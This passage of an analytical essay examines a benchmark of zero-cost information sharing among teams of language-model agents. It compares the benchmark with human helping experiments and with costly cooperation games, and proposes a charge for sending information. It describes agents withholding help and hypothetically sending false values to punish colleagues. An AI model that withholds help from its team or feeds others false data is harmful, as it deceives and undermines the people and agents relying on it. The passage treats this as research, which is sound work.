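Few benchmarks try to separate skill from willingness as directly as Yadav and colleagues did by automating each half of the exchange. Melting Pot trained agents on a shared reward, and HiddenBench made agents post every fact they knew. Both methods would be useful here too, since automatic requests may overload the agents they are meant to test. For example, experimenters could pay each agent a tenth of the group's revenue. No agent could then get ahead by withholding, and a team that still failed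 would most likely lack skill.

A comparison with the maze task of Davidson and colleagues suggests that separate earnings matter for o3. Two copies of o3 scored 0.88 out of 1 in the maze, where partners succeed or fail together, so o3 can work well with its own copies. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.48 there, but in the zero-cost task, where agents earn separately, its teams completed almost four times as many tasks as o3's. The maze had only two agents, though, and o3 may have had more trouble working with nine other agents than with one.

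### What the task leaves out

Agents in this task have no temptation to refuse to help their colleagues, because refusing can't raise their own revenue within a round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents sent their colleagues nearly everything they needed, but this is weak evidence that they would do so if it reduced their own revenue.

In the zero-cost task, an agent loses no money by answering someone who never answers back, so the best policy is to help everyone unconditionally. In CoopEval, the same policy would lose points to defectors. A developer who trained agents only on tasks where helping is free might produce something like the Melting Pot agents that had learned to cooperate with everyone and did badly when their partners didn't cooperate.

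Punishment is mostly missing too. An agent can't fine a colleague who ignores its requests, and if it stops helping that colleague, the group earns less. The rules allow one harsh form of retaliation, sending a false value, which costs the recipient $5,000 and the sender nothing. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments had to pay to punish, and could see how much each group member had contributed. An agent here knows how a colleague has treated its requests, but learns how that colleague has treated other agents' requests only if somebody mentions it. Yadav and colleagues' response rate counts a false value the same as no answer, so it doesn't show whether agents used false values as punishment.

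Every team consisted of ten copies of one model, so the results don't show how helpful agents would do alongside an unhelpful one. Judging by the rules, a single refuser could do serious damage. Suppose nine agents always ask, answer and submit, while the tenth asks and submits but never answers. At the start, the tenth agent is the only holder of ten of the 100 pieces, and about 35 percent of random four-piece tasks need at least one of those ten. The rules mention no way to exchange a task that an agent can't finish, so the task would take up one of that agent's two places for open tasks until the game ends.

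On average, an agent would finish about 1.9 tasks in each place before getting stuck (0.65 ÷ 0.35). Each of the nine helpful agents would complete fewer than four tasks, instead of about 20. The refuser would receive everything it asked for and could complete up to 20. The team would finish roughly 50 tasks, a quarter of the ceiling, even though nine of its ten members had cooperated fully. A team's total can be a very poor measure of how willing its average member is to help. The refuser would also finish more than $160,000 ahead of each colleague, a large reward for an agent that cares about rank.

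Yadav and colleagues did not test people on the task, so we can't tell whether a human team would score above or below 79 percent of the ceiling. Results from other benchmarks don't settle the question. People were nearly perfect in the divided kitchen of Collab-Overcooked, but they solved fewer than 40 percent of the hidden-profile tasks after discussion. Ten people tracking 100 pieces of information and hundreds of messages might miss many requests even if they were perfectly willing to help.

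Finally, sending a message takes attention even when it costs no money. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that the rate of unprompted help fell from 86 percent to 43 percent and then to 0 as they cut the helper's turns. When they added an instruction to help, the rate of help returned to 87 percent.

### Does free helping predict costly helping?

A benchmark of zero-cost help would be more useful if models that did well on it also helped when they had to give something up. Psychologists have used a test of "social mindfulness" to look for this connection in people. One person takes an item from a small set, such as three green apples and a red one, knowing that somebody else will choose next. Taking the red apple leaves the next person with only green ones, while taking a green apple leaves them a choice of color.

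*Social mindfulness is normative when costs are low* (Engel and Van Lange, 2021) reports that 60 to 70 percent of people in the laboratory leave the other person a choice. Some of them may just like the more plentiful item, so, as in the zero-cost task, behavior that looks considerate may come from a person who wasn't thinking about the other at all. In one study the paper cites, 63 percent of participants left a choice, but the figure fell to 36 percent after the researchers subtracted those who had wanted the more plentiful item anyway.

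The usual measure of costly giving is social value orientation. People choose repeatedly between ways of dividing points or money with a stranger, and researchers calculate how much weight they give to the stranger's share. In the earlier studies that Engel and Van Lange cite, the correlation between social mindfulness and social value orientation ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, so each measure accounts for only 2 to 16 percent of the variance in the other. People who are considerate in small things tend to be a little more generous with money, but the link is too weak to predict what a particular person will do.

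Engel and Van Lange then tested what happens when helping costs more. In one version, 30 students in Hamburg each decided whether to let a second student earn 6 tokens instead of 3. A student who helped earned 6 tokens, while one who refused earned a set amount from 5 to 12. Each student made the decision for all eight amounts.

| Tokens the student gave up by helping | −1 (a gain) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 6 |
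|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who helped, out of 30 | 27 | 28 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Half of the students who helped for free stopped when helping cost one token, even though the other student would have gained three. Almost everyone helped when it was free, so the free task couldn't have shown which students would pay to help. Social value orientation predicted the cost at which a student stopped helping in this version. It didn't predict this in two other versions with the same costs, but each version had about 30 students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

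Relative standing affected helping less than money did. In a fourth version, helping never cost the first student anything, but the second student could finish ahead. About 80 percent helped when both would earn the same, compared with 63 percent when the second student would finish at least 4 tokens ahead. So some people withhold free help to avoid falling behind. If language models behave similarly, the revenue board in the zero-cost task could explain some refusals, but probably not most of o3's.

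There is less evidence about language models. CoopEval and the zero-cost task share no models. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested three of the eight models from the zero-cost task in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game. The prompts didn't state a goal, and the opponent either always cooperated or always defected. Some prompts described the game neutrally, while others told a story in which cooperating was the ethical choice, such as a company deciding whether to respect its users' privacy.

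| | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly cooperation, neutral description | 20.1% | 17.8% | 0.7% |
| Costly cooperation, ethical stories | 46.9% | 30.1% | 15.3% |
| Zero-cost task, share of the ceiling | 50.4% | 30.5% | 45.8% |
| Zero-cost task, response rate | 94.6% | 65.9% | 52.0% |
| Response rate in Auto-Request | 76.5% | 93.8% | 95.7% |

Whether the three models rank the same on free helping as on costly cooperation depends on how free helping is measured. When agents made their own requests, the models' response rates put them in the same order as costly cooperation did. When software made the requests, which is how Yadav and colleagues measure willingness, the order was reversed. Any given order of three models has a one-in-six chance of occurring at random, so neither result is good evidence of a connection. Backmann and colleagues used a preview version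 of Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off, which may behave differently from the model in the zero-cost task.

Low cooperation in these games doesn't necessarily mean the models were unwilling to cooperate. The opponents never reacted, so a model that defected earned more in every round and lost nothing later. With the neutral description, DeepSeek-R1 earned 99.5 percent of the attainable payoff, which is excellent play if the aim is to earn points. Agents running DeepSeek-R1 might still share readily when the prompt tells them to maximize the group's revenue, as they did once software made the requests.

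A model's rate of costly cooperation also varies from one game to another. With a neutral description, o3-mini cooperated 20 percent of the time in Backmann and colleagues' games, but it contributed 46 to 63 percent of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game. Neither prompt stated a goal. If one costly game poorly predicts how a model plays another, a zero-cost game is unlikely to predict it better.

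### Putting a price on sending

A more direct test would use the same models and change only the price of sending in the zero-cost task. Yadav and colleagues have already tested the standard game, where sending is free, and a version with a sharing bonus, where agents are paid $1,000 to send. Charging agents to send would turn the task into a social dilemma.

The right charge depends on how much a piece of information is worth to the group. An agent starts with 10 of the 100 pieces, so on average it lacks 90 percent of the four pieces that a task requires, or 3.6 pieces. A finished task earns $10,000, which works out at about $2,800 for each piece that a colleague sends. If senders pay a charge for each piece, and the money leaves the game, then

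sender's loss = charge

group's gain = about $2,800 − charge

At the start of the game, any charge between zero and about $2,800 per piece would therefore create a social dilemma. Each agent would earn more by refusing to send pieces, but all would earn more if everyone sent them. If the charge were $1,000, an agent that sent the average number of pieces a task requires, 3.6, would pay $3,600. The next table shows its earnings for each task it could complete if its colleagues answered its requests.

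| | Colleagues send | Colleagues refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends | $6,400 | −$3,600 |
| The agent refuses | $10,000 | Almost nothing |

These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. At this charge, a piece is worth 2.8 times what it costs to send, close to the ratio of 3 to 1 at which half of the helpful students in Hamburg stopped helping. A charge of about $1,400 would lower the ratio to 2 to 1, the same as in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma and Fehr and Gächter's public goods game. Researchers could then compare the same trade-off across all three settings.

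The upper limit of $2,800 is cautious because recipients keep each piece and can use it again. Near the end of a perfect run, an agent would hold about 60 pieces and lack only 1.6 of the pieces needed for an average task, so each missing piece would be worth about $6,250. Over the whole run, the team would need about 500 transfers to complete its 204 tasks, or one for every $4,000 of revenue. So a charge below $2,800 would preserve the dilemma for most of the game. In the final round, sending is often useless because the recipient has already taken its last turn.

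The price would help to separate the explanations for a low score, since each predicts a different response.

| Kind of agent | $1,000 bonus | No charge | $1,000 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the group's revenue | Sends | Sends | Sends |
| Maximizes its own revenue | Sends | May send or refuse | Refuses, unless it expects something in return |
| Has too many messages to handle | Misses some requests | Misses about as many | Misses about as many |

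Published results cover only the first two prices. Output from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed between them, which fits an agent that maximizes the group's revenue, but also one that maximizes its own revenue and happens to send when sending is free. A charge for sending would distinguish the two, so it would be most informative for the models that now look most cooperative.

Two features of the task would complicate the result. First, a charge gives even a group-minded agent a possible reason to refuse. As with the $1,000 bonus, if four pieces are missing and each of the other three holders is less than about 46 percent likely to send theirs, the charge is larger than the group's expected gain from the agent sending its piece. Experimenters could remove this doubt by giving the agent scripted colleagues that always answer and telling it that they do.

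The other complication is that a selfish agent might pay $1,000 now to encourage a colleague to help it later. Reshuffling the agents' names each round, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did, wouldn't fully prevent this, because the directory would let an agent recognize colleagues by the pieces they hold. A game of two or three rounds would work better, leaving little time to repay a favor.

The experiment should also vary the instruction. Yadav and colleagues told every agent to maximize the group's revenue, so their results don't show how much of the sharing that instruction caused. Agents in half of the teams could instead be told, as in CoopEval, to maximize only their own earnings. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents shared just as much under that instruction when sending was free, their high score would come from a habit of answering requests. The $1,000 charge would then test whether they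 keep the habit when it costs them money.
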